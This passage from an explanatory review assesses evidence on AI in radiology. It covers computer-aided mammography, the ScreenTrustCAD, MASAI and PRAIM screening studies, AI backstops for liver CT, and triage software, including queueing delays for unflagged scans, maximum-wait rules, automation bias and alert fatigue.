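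Fenton's data came from the early years of CAD, when most clinics still used film. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined about 626,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, four-fifths of them read with CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with CAD and 87.3 percent without it. Specificity was almost identical, and radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in both groups. Among radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was lower with CAD.

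The favorable trial and the disappointing population data are not directly comparable. The trial compared one reader plus CAD with two readers, whereas Fenton and Lehman compared readers with and without CAD in a country where most mammograms have one reader. Still, a fall in sensitivity is odd for a tool that only adds marks after the radiologist has finished looking. One explanation is that readers search less thoroughly the first time when they expect the software to catch what they miss.

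### Marks from the start, or after a first opinion

In concurrent reading, the reader receives the scan with the AI's marks already on it and makes the decision. This saves time, but the reader may end up checking marks instead of searching the image. An extreme example comes from outside radiology, in capsule endoscopy, where the patient swallows a small camera. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* found that readers missed 18 of 1,550 lesions with AI and 211 without it. But every lesion they recorded with AI was one the software had flagged. The readers were only accepting or rejecting the AI's marks, so they would probably have missed any lesion the software missed.

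That matters more when the software misses many lesions. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, the AI alone found 71.0 percent of liver metastases from bowel cancer on CT, and 85.3 percent of those at least 10 mm across. Readers who checked only its marks would have missed nearly three in ten metastases. The study's readers evidently did more than that, because their sensitivity rose with AI when they reported only suspicious lesions, and their specificity did not fall.

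When AI is the second reader, radiologists search the image independently first, but they then have to look again. Reading first may not protect them from wrong suggestions. Pesapane's readers followed these almost as often when they had made their own assessment first as when they had not. His experiment did not test cases where the AI leaves a cancer unmarked, which is where an independent search should help most.

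### Three large screening studies

Three studies in European screening programs tested other arrangements on real patients. All three compared AI with standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently and a consensus discussion settles the suspicious cases.

ScreenTrustCAD, in Stockholm, tested AI in place of one of the two radiologists reading each mammogram (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), also in Sweden, used the AI's score to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram (final results in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In PRAIM, in Germany, the AI tagged likely normal mammograms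 in advance and prompted radiologists to reconsider some that they had called normal (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

| | ScreenTrustCAD | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Two radiologists and AI read every mammogram | Randomized trial | Observational; radiologists chose when to use AI |
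| Women | 55,581 | 105,934 | 461,818 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000, AI vs standard | 4.7 vs 4.5 | 6.4 vs 5.0 | 6.7 vs 5.7 (adjusted) |
| Recalls, AI vs standard | 4% fewer | 2.2% vs 2.0% (interim analysis) | 3.7% vs 3.8% (adjusted) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000, AI vs standard | Not an outcome | 1.55 vs 1.76 | Follow-up needed |
| Reading workload | AI does one of the two initial readings | 44% lower | 57% lower in a simulation |

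Interval cancers are cancers found after a normal screening result and before the next round. They are the best available count of what screening missed, although some grow too fast for any reader to have found them earlier. The MASAI recall rates come from *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, which summarizes results for the first 80,033 women. The detection rates cover the full trial and come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

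### AI in place of one of two readers

In ScreenTrustCAD, neither radiologist knew what the other or the AI had concluded. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. They could see the AI's score and markings during this discussion.

Because both radiologists and the AI read every mammogram, the results show the effect of replacing one radiologist with AI. All three readers together led to 269 cancer diagnoses. Two radiologists without AI would have found 250 of these cancers, so 19 depended on the AI's flag alone. The first radiologist plus AI would have found 261, so 8 depended on the second radiologist. With AI in place of the second radiologist, screening would therefore have found 19 more cancers but missed 8 that two radiologists would have found, for a net gain of 11.

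The AI's flags alone led to 246 of the diagnoses, close to the 250 from two radiologists. Two radiologists still discussed every flagged case, so this result doesn't show that AI can succeed by itself. The discussions are also a second opportunity for error. As the previous section noted, the radiologists recalled far fewer of the women flagged only by AI than of those flagged by only one radiologist. The trial could not count cancers in women who were never recalled, so it can't show how many of those dismissals were wrong.

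The investigators chose the AI after comparing three commercial systems, and set its threshold using 6,625 older examinations from two Stockholm hospitals, including the one that ran the trial. A hospital that installs the same product with a standard threshold could get different results. Lunit, which makes the software, helped fund the study.

In 2023 the Karolinska Institute fully replaced one reader with AI. Karin Dembrower told a conference that cancer detection rose and recalls fell, although the AI flagged more examinations, according to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings*. Allegretto's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch study in which one radiologist plus AI found more cancers than two radiologists, regardless of breast density.

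### Letting the AI's score decide how many people read

In the MASAI trial, software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Compared with double reading, this cut the number of readings by 44.3 percent, from two per woman to about 1.1, so roughly one mammogram in nine must have had a second reader.

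The main danger is a cancer that the AI scores too low, because the same error also removes the second reader. Norwegian screening data give some idea of how often this could happen. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the software version that MASAI used gave 87.1 percent of cancers detected at screening a score of 10. MASAI's rule would have sent the other 12.9 percent to a single reader. Only 45.0 percent of interval cancers had scored 10, so the rule would also have sent more than half of the cancers that Norwegian screening missed to a single reader.

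Despite this, MASAI's AI group had no more interval cancers than the control group (82 compared with 93), according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial met its goal of showing that AI would not increase the rate by more than 20 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The university's headline is "fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference of 11 cancers among almost 106,000 women could easily be due to chance.

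The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, at 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. But in a screening trial, sensitivity has a particular meaning:

sensitivity = cancers detected at screening / (cancers detected at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80 percent, with AI and 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76), or about 74 percent, without it. The difference comes almost entirely from the additional cancers detected at screening. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The other 1.2 would either have appeared later, perhaps at the next screening, or never have caused problems, in which case finding them is called overdiagnosis. Overdiagnosis increases sensitivity but exposes women to treatment they don't need.

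It's unclear how many of the additional cancers fall into each category. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel considers the benefit real because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. In the interim analysis, however, 60 of the 244 cancers in the AI group were in situ, compared with 38 of 203 in the control group. Later screening rounds should help settle the question, because cancers that AI merely found earlier should then be missing from the AI group.

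### PRAIM's second look at cases called normal

In PRAIM, the AI tagged the least suspicious mammograms, more than half of the total, as "normal" in the reading list. For the most suspicious 1.5 percent, it provided a "safety net". The radiologist first read the mammogram without any AI marks, and an alert appeared only if they called it normal. The software then reopened the case, outlined the suspicious area and asked them to reconsider. They could change their answer or keep it.

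This design avoids several problems with older CAD. The radiologist has already searched the image, and does not have to dismiss marks on cases they found suspicious anyway. The numbers also show how much work each alert created:

| Safety-net step, among 260,739 women in the AI group | Number |
|---|---|
| AI rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
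| Radiologist changed their answer | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in seven recalls in the AI group, but a recall burdens the woman much more than an alert burdens the radiologist. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds reading safety-net cases, compared with 30 seconds for mammograms with neither an alert nor a normal tag. Eisemann and colleagues say the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This is plausible because 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0 per 1,000 between the groups.

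Radiologists kept their answer in the other 1,156 cases. Some of these women may have had cancer, which would mean the radiologist overruled a correct alert. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check this after two to three years of follow-up, which will also show whether PRAIM reduced interval cancers.

The overall comparison in PRAIM is weaker than the study's size suggests. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before deciding which viewer to use. Some read the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the difficult ones. To correct for this, the investigators gave more weight to mammograms that had a similar chance of ending up in either group. The AI group's recall rate was higher than the control group's before this adjustment (44.5 versus 38.4 per 1,000) and slightly lower afterwards. Further analyses supported the adjusted result, but the claim that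 AI found more cancers without more recalls depends on the statistical model. Some of the authors are also affiliated with the vendor, Vara.

### Clearing normal scans without a person

If the AI is nearly always right when it tags a mammogram as normal, a screening program could save a great deal of time by leaving those mammograms unread. Eisemann and colleagues simulated this with their own data. Automatically clearing every mammogram tagged as normal would have reduced readings by 56.7 percent and recalls by 15.0 percent. The cancer detection rate would have been 16.7 percent higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6 percent higher when radiologists read the tagged mammograms too.

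Radiologists found few cancers among the mammograms that the software had tagged normal. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women with such mammograms, and 20 had cancer. Across both groups, the count was 45 cancers in 262,055 mammograms tagged normal, or about one in 5,800. A person looking for something so rare may become less alert, so the human check may be less useful than it seems.

The simulation counts only the cancers that radiologists found, so it leaves out any that both they and the AI missed. The tag may also have affected the readers. In the control group, whose readers could not see the tag in their viewer when they reported, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 tagged mammograms, or 0.23 per 1,000. In the AI group they found 0.13 per 1,000. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. The difference is near the limit of what chance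 could plausibly produce, and the groups were not randomized. But such a difference would be expected if readers looked less carefully at mammograms tagged "normal", and they did spend less time on them.

The same arrangement can be much less safe for another disease. *A multicenter clinical AI system study for detection and diagnosis* tested a liver CT system on 13,192 consecutive patients. The system classified 76 percent of them as low risk and was right in 99.0 percent of those cases, which means it wrongly classified about 100 of some 10,000 patients as low risk. In lung screening, *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* estimated that AI could have cut the workload by 49 percent across 990 CT scans. The AI missed findings or rated them too low on 29 scans that the reference reading had classified as positive or intermediate. None of the lung cancers treated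 during the study were among these 29 scans, all of which would count as negative under newer criteria. The safety of clearing scans therefore also depends on how a screening program defines a finding that needs follow-up.

### Checking reports that a radiologist has already signed

AI can also work as a backstop. The radiologist reads the scan as usual, the AI analyses it separately, and someone reviews the cases where their findings differ. The software cannot influence the first reading directly, but a radiologist who knows about the backstop may rely on it.

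*Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on liver lesions in 10,333 patients who had contrast-enhanced CT in routine care. Alibaba's DAMO Academy developed the system, LiON, with Shengjing Hospital and others. The trial's registration, China Medical University's *Interventional AI-Human Collaboration for Liver Tumor Diagnosis*, specifies that radiologists read without AI and that a senior radiologist or a panel of specialists settles any disagreement.

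The collaboration found 51 lesions that radiologists had overlooked (one per 203 patients), of which 15 were malignant (one per 689 patients). Radiologists amended 37 reports, and 22 cases went to a multidisciplinary team. Zhang and colleagues say that care changed for a subset of patients. In *解药｜如何在AI辅助下诊断早期肝癌？* (2026), the Chinese news magazine Caixin reports that treatment changed immediately for four patients, whereas Xinhua's *Chinese AI diagnostic model detects 15 missed liver cancer cases* (2026) gives the impression that treatment plans changed for the 15 patients.

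One of the patients, a 65-year-old with a history of bladder cancer, had normal liver function tests and tumor markers. The first radiologist noticed only a calcification in the liver. The AI identified a metastasis, and the doctors amended the report and recommended chemotherapy, according to 赵 (2026), in *两个月发现15例漏诊，达摩院肝癌AI模型登上顶刊*. The overlooked metastases averaged about 1 cm across. In patients with cancer elsewhere, the original tumor can draw attention away from such small lesions.

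These results show that a backstop can find real misses in routine care, but without a comparison group, the trial could not show whether it is better than having a second radiologist check the same scans. The trial also excluded poor-quality scans and patients who had recently had certain operations, and it did not establish that patients lived longer.

Reviewing disagreements can also be very burdensome. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared AI outputs with radiologists' reports on 650 chest CTs and found at least one difference in 546 of them. A chest radiologist reviewed these and agreed with the original report in all but two. At that rate, a hospital would need more than 270 expert reviews to find one report that needed changing. Many of the differences concerned the size or location of small nodules, so a backstop that only alerted the hospital to nodules needing action would have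 required fewer reviews, but 340 of the CTs still had differences involving such nodules.

In *Enabling earlier detection of spinal lesions in CT imaging with artificial intelligence*, AI found malignant spinal lesions in 37 patients before clinical reports mentioned them. The reviewing radiologist could see the lesions on the earlier scan in 25 of these patients. In the other 12, the lesions were not identifiable without AI, so it would be unfair to count them as misses by the first reader. The investigators excluded another 163 AI-flagged cases from the analysis, which makes it hard to estimate how useful the alerts would be in practice.

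### Whether people and AI should divide the cases

Most of these arrangements assume that a radiologist with AI will do better than either alone. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but on average its predictions did not improve their accuracy, while access to the patient's clinical history did.

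The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight when combining it with their own judgment. They also mistakenly treated it as independent evidence when it often rested on the same features they had already seen. Suppose a patient has a 20 percent chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. Independent evidence of the same strength from the AI would raise them to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. But if the AI is responding only to the same shadow, the chance is still 50 percent.

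Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by AI. AI would handle the cases where its confidence is high, and radiologists would handle the rest.

Hospitals could perhaps give AI only to the radiologists it helps, but those radiologists are hard to identify. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analyzed 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that the effect of AI varied widely. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict the effect, and the weaker radiologists did not consistently gain the most. By contrast, the least experienced readers gained far more in the aneurysm study in the previous section, but it had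 only nine readers.

Dividing the work between radiologist and AI is easiest to justify when the question is narrow, as in breast screening. A chest X-ray can show hundreds of different findings, and an AI that tests for 15 of them can rule out all 15 with high confidence in a patient who has some other abnormality. A radiologist who reads the whole image has some chance of noticing it. Average accuracy on common findings is a poor guide to how often an AI misses such cases, and a test set may contain too few of them to measure this.

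Errors are also harder to discover when AI clears scans on its own. A cancer missed by a radiologist usually affects one patient, and a colleague may notice the mistake, while a software fault can affect every similar scan until someone detects it. PRAIM's vendor updated its AI models three times during the study. If an update had made the "normal" tag less reliable and nobody had been reading the tagged mammograms, the first sign might have been an increase in interval cancers a year or two later. A program could have people read a random sample of cleared scans, but at one known cancer per 5,800 scans, a sample of 10,000 would be expected to contain fewer than two cancers.

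Letting AI read scans without a doctor also raises the question of who is responsible for a missed diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues call for guidelines on when AI may replace human double reading, and for an assessment of the legal implications. Liability is a serious obstacle, but it doesn't show that patients are safer with a human reader. Requiring a radiologist to sign thousands of scans after looking at each for a few seconds would give the hospital someone to hold responsible, but might do little to prevent errors.

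On present evidence, it is defensible to let AI clear mammograms at the very low end of its scale without a radiologist, provided that the program follows up interval cancers and reviews a sample of the mammograms the AI clears. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gives good reason to doubt that AI assistance always helps radiologists, but weaker reason to remove them from reading chest X-rays, because the AI did not check for everything a radiologist might find.

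### How far the screening results apply elsewhere

Breast screening is an unusually favorable place to introduce AI. Every woman has the same standard views, the main question is always whether she has breast cancer, and few women do. In the European programs, two people normally read each mammogram, so AI can replace one and still leave a human reader. There is also time for a consensus discussion before anyone acts on the result.

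An emergency CT usually has one reader, who may be on a night shift and must look for many conditions at once. Removing that reader would leave nobody to read the scan. MASAI shows that AI can safely take over some of the second readings in a two-reader program, but not what would happen if a hospital added AI for a lone reader or used it to let that reader work faster. The CAD studies give reason for caution because they concerned software used largely with single reading.

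AI performance also varies more in general imaging. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* tested a system for 16 features on CT scans of the chest and abdomen. The system outperformed individual radiologists on several measurements and on some findings in the blood vessels and bones, but did worse on urinary stones and small lesions in solid organs. A hospital might reasonably let such a system measure an aorta with little supervision but still want a radiologist to search the liver fully.

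Even when the AI detects disease accurately, the surrounding workflow may limit its value. In a British randomized trial, using AI to move suspicious chest X-rays up the reading list had no significant effect on the lung cancer pathway (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*).

For a single reader, PRAIM's second look and the liver backstop are the most promising ideas to borrow, because both leave the first search to a person. In an emergency, the alert would have to arrive before the patient goes home or into surgery, so a check within minutes of the first reading would be much more useful than a review the next day. A better test of AI with general CT, Shengjing Hospital's *Pragmatic RCT of AI-Assisted Reading for Malignant Hepatic Lesions on CE-CT*, has not yet begun recruiting. It will randomize liver CT reading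 at several centers and compare how many clinically significant malignant lesions radiologists miss with and without AI.

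## Triage software and the scans it does not flag

Triage software changes the order in which a radiologist reads emergency scans, so a hospital can use it even when it has only one radiologist on duty and can't give every scan a second reader. It seems one of the safest ways to use AI because a person still reads every scan. The main risk concerns the scans it doesn't flag, because they move down the list when others move up, and doctors may treat the absence of an alert as a negative result.

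### From the scanner to the front of the list

Triage software checks each scan's type and body part, often from the file header, and analyses only the types it was built for. Each product looks for a particular emergency, such as bleeding inside the skull, a blocked brain artery, a clot in the lungs (pulmonary embolism) or a collapsed lung with air around it (pneumothorax). The software moves suspected cases up the reading list or flags them there, and may also alert the team that would treat the patient.

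Without triage software, many departments read scans in order of arrival, except those the ordering doctor marks as urgent. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) points out that these markings are often incomplete or ambiguous.

US regulators classify triage software as a notification tool. Under the FDA's definition, reproduced by the medical-software consultancy Innolitics, it notifies designated clinicians that a time-sensitive scan is ready for review. It does not remove any scan from the list, and the usual standard of care remains the default for every patient. The reasoning seems to be that a patient is no worse off if the software misses a bleed, because a radiologist will still read the scan in its normal turn. But that turn comes later when other scans move ahead of it. Manufacturers must test accuracy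 and triage effectiveness. The regulation's example of effectiveness, quoted in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, is a shorter time to review for prioritized images.

### How much longer an unflagged scan waits

Suppose one radiologist reads 6 scans an hour, or one every 10 minutes on average, and 5 scans arrive each hour. The load, *r*, is the share of the time the radiologist is busy, here 5/6. Scans arrive at random, so they sometimes bunch together and form a queue. If the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, the mean time from arrival to completed reading is:

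reading time / (1 − *r*) = 10 / (1/6) = 60 minutes

Now suppose the software flags 10 percent of scans, close to the share in the earlier head CT example, and the radiologist interrupts other work to read them. The flagged load, *r1*, is 0.5/6, or 0.083. Flagged scans never wait for unflagged ones, so they form a short queue of their own:

flagged scans: reading time / (1 − *r1*) = 10.9 minutes

An unflagged scan has to wait for everything already ahead of it, and also for any flagged scans that arrive before the radiologist has finished reading it:

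unflagged scans: reading time / ((1 − *r1*)(1 − *r*)) = 65.5 minutes

Both formulas follow from a general equation in lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The average over all scans is still 60 minutes, because triage changes the order of reading without adding reading time. On average, flagged scans are read 49 minutes sooner, and unflagged scans, which outnumber them nine to one, are read 5.5 minutes later.

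Triage benefits patients with bleeds overall. If the software flags 90 percent of bleeds, the radiologist finishes reading the average scan with a bleed after about 16 minutes, instead of 60 without triage. But if the software misses a bleed, the radiologist finishes reading that scan after 65.5 minutes, longer than without triage.

| Scans arriving per hour | Share flagged | Mean minutes without triage | Mean minutes, flagged | Mean minutes, unflagged |
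|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 20.0 | 10.5 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 10% | 60.0 | 10.9 | 65.5 |
| 5 | 30% | 60.0 | 13.3 | 80.0 |
| 5.5 | 10% | 120.0 | 11.0 | 132.1 |

Triage software makes little difference on a quiet shift, but on a busy one it saves more time for flagged scans and adds more delay for the rest. The delay also grows with the share of scans flagged, which matters for hospitals that run several triage products on one reading list.

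The formulas assume that scans arrive randomly at a steady average rate, that reading times vary randomly around the same mean for all scans, and that the software analyses scans instantly. The 10-minute mean is realistic for head CT. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* cites averages of about 8 minutes for a normal scan and 13 to 14 minutes for one with a bleed.

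The formulas also assume that the radiologist stops reading the current scan as soon as a flagged one arrives and later resumes without losing time. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) make the same assumption in their FDA queueing model, *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, because many triage products are designed for immediate reading. They note, however, that some radiologists may prefer to finish the current scan first. In the example, doing so would raise the mean for flagged scans to 19.1 minutes and reduce it for the rest to 64.5.

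Averages also don't show how long the longest waits are. According to a queueing text from KTH, the Swedish technical university, it is not uncommon in such a queue for a scan to take two, three or even four times the mean. With a mean of 60 minutes, about one scan in 20 would take more than three hours even without triage.

Patients can also wait longer if they have an emergency that no installed product is designed to detect. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, simulated a reading list with one AI for blocked brain arteries and another for subdural bleeds, which collect beneath the brain's outer covering. Neither AI flagged subarachnoid bleeds, which occur closer to the brain's surface. Patients with the first two conditions waited less, but those with subarachnoid bleeds waited much longer. The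 scenario is artificial, since FDA-cleared bleed products generally target any bleeding inside the skull. But a patient with a torn aorta could face a similar delay at a hospital whose products detect only bleeds and clots.

### A maximum wait for unflagged scans

A hospital can limit these delays by moving any scan to the front of the list once it has waited a set time. Baltruschat and colleagues tested this in a simulation of about a million chest X-rays, using arrival and reporting times from a university hospital in Hamburg. Their AI missed 18 percent of pneumothoraces at the threshold used in the table.

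| Order of reading | Mean time, pneumothorax | Longest time, pneumothorax | Mean time, normal X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 min | 890 min | 80.2 min |
| AI triage | 35.6 min | 1,178 min | 113.9 min |
| AI triage with a maximum wait | 38.5 min | 979 min | 114.4 min |

Triage more than halved the mean time for pneumothorax but lengthened the longest time by almost five hours. Setting a maximum wait removed about two-thirds of that increase and added only three minutes to the mean. Making the AI more sensitive didn't achieve this. When Baltruschat and colleagues lowered the threshold so that the AI missed only 5 percent of pneumothoraces, the longest time was 1,293 minutes. One likely reason is that the lower threshold put more false alarms ahead of the few cases the AI still missed.

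This simulation covered one hospital, and the longest time depends on a handful of extreme cases. Still, the principle is sound and the rule is easy to introduce. The woman with the thin bleed in the first section waited five hours for a reader, and a two-hour limit could have brought her scan forward by about three hours. The limit has to suit the backlog, because if most unflagged scans already take more than an hour, a one-hour limit would move much of the list to the front and largely restore the order of arrival.

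### What happened in real hospitals

The best recent evidence on lung clots comes from the University of Chicago. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,252 CT scans from before and after the hospital introduced Aidoc's triage product. Among scans that showed a clot, the mean time to the first report fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes during working hours. On nights, weekends and holidays it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, which could be chance. A queueing model using the hospital's own data predicted savings of 29.6 minutes during working hours and 2.1 minutes at other times, close to the observed savings.

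In the same model, adding a fourth radiologist during working hours would have nearly eliminated the benefit of triage, so a well-staffed department has little reason to expect much from it. Unflagged scans at Chicago were probably delayed only slightly because, judging by the model's inputs, the software flagged only about one in 200 of all the scans on these radiologists' lists.

The study has weaknesses. The investigators discarded 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans because the recorded scan time came after the report time. They also averaged the waiting times for flagged and missed clots together, so the results don't show how long patients with missed clots waited.

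Thompson and colleagues review earlier studies that disagree about how much time triage software saves. Batra's team found a significant saving of 12 minutes, while Schmuelling's and Rothenberg's found savings of 7 and 8 minutes that could have been due to chance. For clots found on scans ordered for another reason, Topff's team saw the median reporting time fall from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148 minutes. Savage's team found no significant change. Differences in staffing and backlog could explain much of this variation, since triage can save far more time on a scan that would otherwise wait for days.

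The most dramatic figure for brain bleeds comes from a deployment cited in *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, where the median time to detection fell from 512 to 19 minutes. Few emergency departments leave head scans unread for more than eight hours, so most should expect a smaller gain. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study in which hospital stays for patients with brain bleeds fell from 10.9 to 9.6 days after AI triage was introduced. The study compared two periods at one hospital, so other changes in care could explain the shorter stay. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports a 59-minute difference between AI and radiologist interpretation times. This difference does not measure the time triage saves, because a radiologist would still need to read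 the scan.

In stroke care, triage software is meant to speed up thrombectomy, the removal of a clot through a catheter guided from the groin to the brain. *Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software*, a meta-analysis of before-and-after comparisons, found that the time from scan to treatment fell by 0.71 standard deviations. Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, also reported faster treatment among 222 patients at one hospital, though one author works for the vendor. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, which studied a different product, found that the time from CT to groin puncture fell from 120 to 99 minutes at primary stroke centers, but patients' outcomes did not differ significantly.

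Studies of the time to thrombectomy can include only patients who had the procedure. If the software missed a blocked artery and nobody else found it in time, the patient would not appear in the results.

The British trial of chest X-ray triage mentioned in the previous section had the strongest study design but the most disappointing result. Woznitza and colleagues randomly switched prioritization on or off each day, for a total of 93,326 X-rays. Prioritization cut the median time to a report from 47 to 34 hours. But the median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, and patients waited 44 days for a lung cancer diagnosis with prioritization and 46 without. Limited capacity for follow-up scans and appointments probably explains why faster reports didn't help. In earlier work by members of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious findings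 for a same-day CT, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 to 32 days.

The British government plans to provide chest X-ray AI to every NHS trust in England by 2029. Its *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* cites early data in which analysis took an average of 4 days, compared with 8 days previously for the most complex cases, but describes no controlled comparison. In Woznitza's trial, AI was available in both groups and only the prioritization differed, so the trial does not rule out other benefits of the software. But it does give trusts good reason to leave prioritization off for X-rays requested by family doctors, as the investigators recommend.

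### When no alert looks like good news

The trial also suggests that a second look offers little protection when the software finds nothing. Of the 558 people diagnosed with lung cancer, 55 had X-rays that the AI rated normal. Radiologists had also reported 33 of these 55 (60 percent) as normal, compared with 53 of the 503 (11 percent) that the AI rated abnormal. Some of the 33 cancers may have been invisible on the X-ray, so the gap doesn't measure false reassurance. When both the AI and the radiologist had rated the X-ray normal, patients waited a median of 177 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had rated it abnormal.

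Automation bias could make the overlap worse, and it affects other clinicians as well as radiologists. An emergency doctor who usually gets bleed alerts within minutes may start to assume that a scan is normal if no alert has arrived after half an hour.

Clearer wording could help. A blank space beside a scan can mean that the analysis failed, that it is still running, or that the software doesn't handle that type of scan. A display could read "Checked for bleeding only, not flagged, awaiting radiologist", with "Not analysed" for scans the software never processed. The word "normal" is best avoided, because radiologists in the German screening study spent less time on mammograms with that tag and may have found fewer cancers among them. That evidence is indirect, and a hospital that changes its labels should check whether staff interpret them correctly.

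### Alert fatigue

Frequent false alarms can cause alert fatigue, in which people respond to alerts more slowly or ignore them. In Woznitza's trial, experts reviewed X-rays on which the AI and the radiologist had disagreed about at least one finding. They judged 447 of the AI's 458 pneumothorax marks on these X-rays to be false. The share of false marks across all X-rays would be lower, because the review left out those on which the AI and the radiologist agreed.

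Woznitza and colleagues describe two ways this could lead to missed disease. Readers who work through many flagged X-rays may become less alert to disease on those the AI classifies as normal, or they may lose trust in the AI and dismiss its correct flags (the "cry wolf" problem). The trial measured neither effect, but this concern is one reason NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments and technology, has not recommended any AI product for interpreting chest X-rays.

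Raising the threshold is the most direct remedy, and its drawbacks may be smaller than expected. In the Hamburg simulation, a more sensitive setting reduced missed pneumothoraces from 18 to 5 percent but raised the false-positive rate from 5 to 20 percent. The mean time for a pneumothorax did not improve: it was 36.7 minutes at the more sensitive setting and 35.6 at the less sensitive one. A less sensitive setting can therefore work just as well for ordering the list, as long as nobody treats an unflagged scan as cleared.

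### Alerts that reach the ward before the radiologist

Alerts sent directly to a treating team can save time, but they can also lead clinicians to act on a false positive. Across 12 FDA-cleared products for blocked brain arteries, Mastrianni and colleagues calculated an average sensitivity of 92.4 percent and specificity of 91.4 percent. If one scanned patient in eight has a blockage, as in their simulation, about four alerts in ten would be false. A stroke specialist can check the images before taking the patient to the procedure room, but a ward doctor with less experience of reading scans may not be able to.

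Radiologists working with AI can make fewer errors in detecting lung clots than the AI makes alone. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, a study at three centers, the AI alone produced 36 false positives and 7 false negatives, while radiologists working with it produced 5 false positives and 2 false negatives. In one of the false positives, the AI mistook lymph nodes for a clot. A doctor who acted on that alert alone could have given blood thinners to a patient who didn't need them.

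Alerts may also change how many patients receive treatment. *Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Guided Pulmonary Embolism Response Team (AIPERT)* describes a US hospital network where AI alerted a specialist team to lung clots. Transfers to the team rose from 36 before the AI to 75 in its second year, and catheter procedures to remove clots rose from 10 to 28. The network may have found patients it had previously missed, or it may have performed procedures on some who would have recovered with medication alone. The study had no control group, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

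A sensible rule would send positive alerts only to the radiologist and to specialists who can interpret the images, label each alert as unconfirmed, and require a qualified person to read the scan before treatment begins. None of these studies compared such a rule with open access to alerts. But in the queue example, a radiologist who interrupts other work finishes a flagged scan in about 11 minutes, so requiring a reading before treatment need not cause much delay.

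The rule is harder to follow at night, when a radiologist may take hours to reach a scan. Kettering General Hospital in England is discussing whether to give emergency and other teams access to AI findings on chest X-rays, especially at night, according to *క్యాన్సర్ను ముందే పసిగడుతున్న ఏఐ!* in the Indian newspaper Sakshi. Clinicians there would still review every X-ray. Before widening access, a hospital should check how accurate its software is on night-time scans. In the emergency department study that reported the 59-minute difference, the AI was less accurate at detecting brain bleeds during night shifts.

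## What the AI shows, and when it should stay silent

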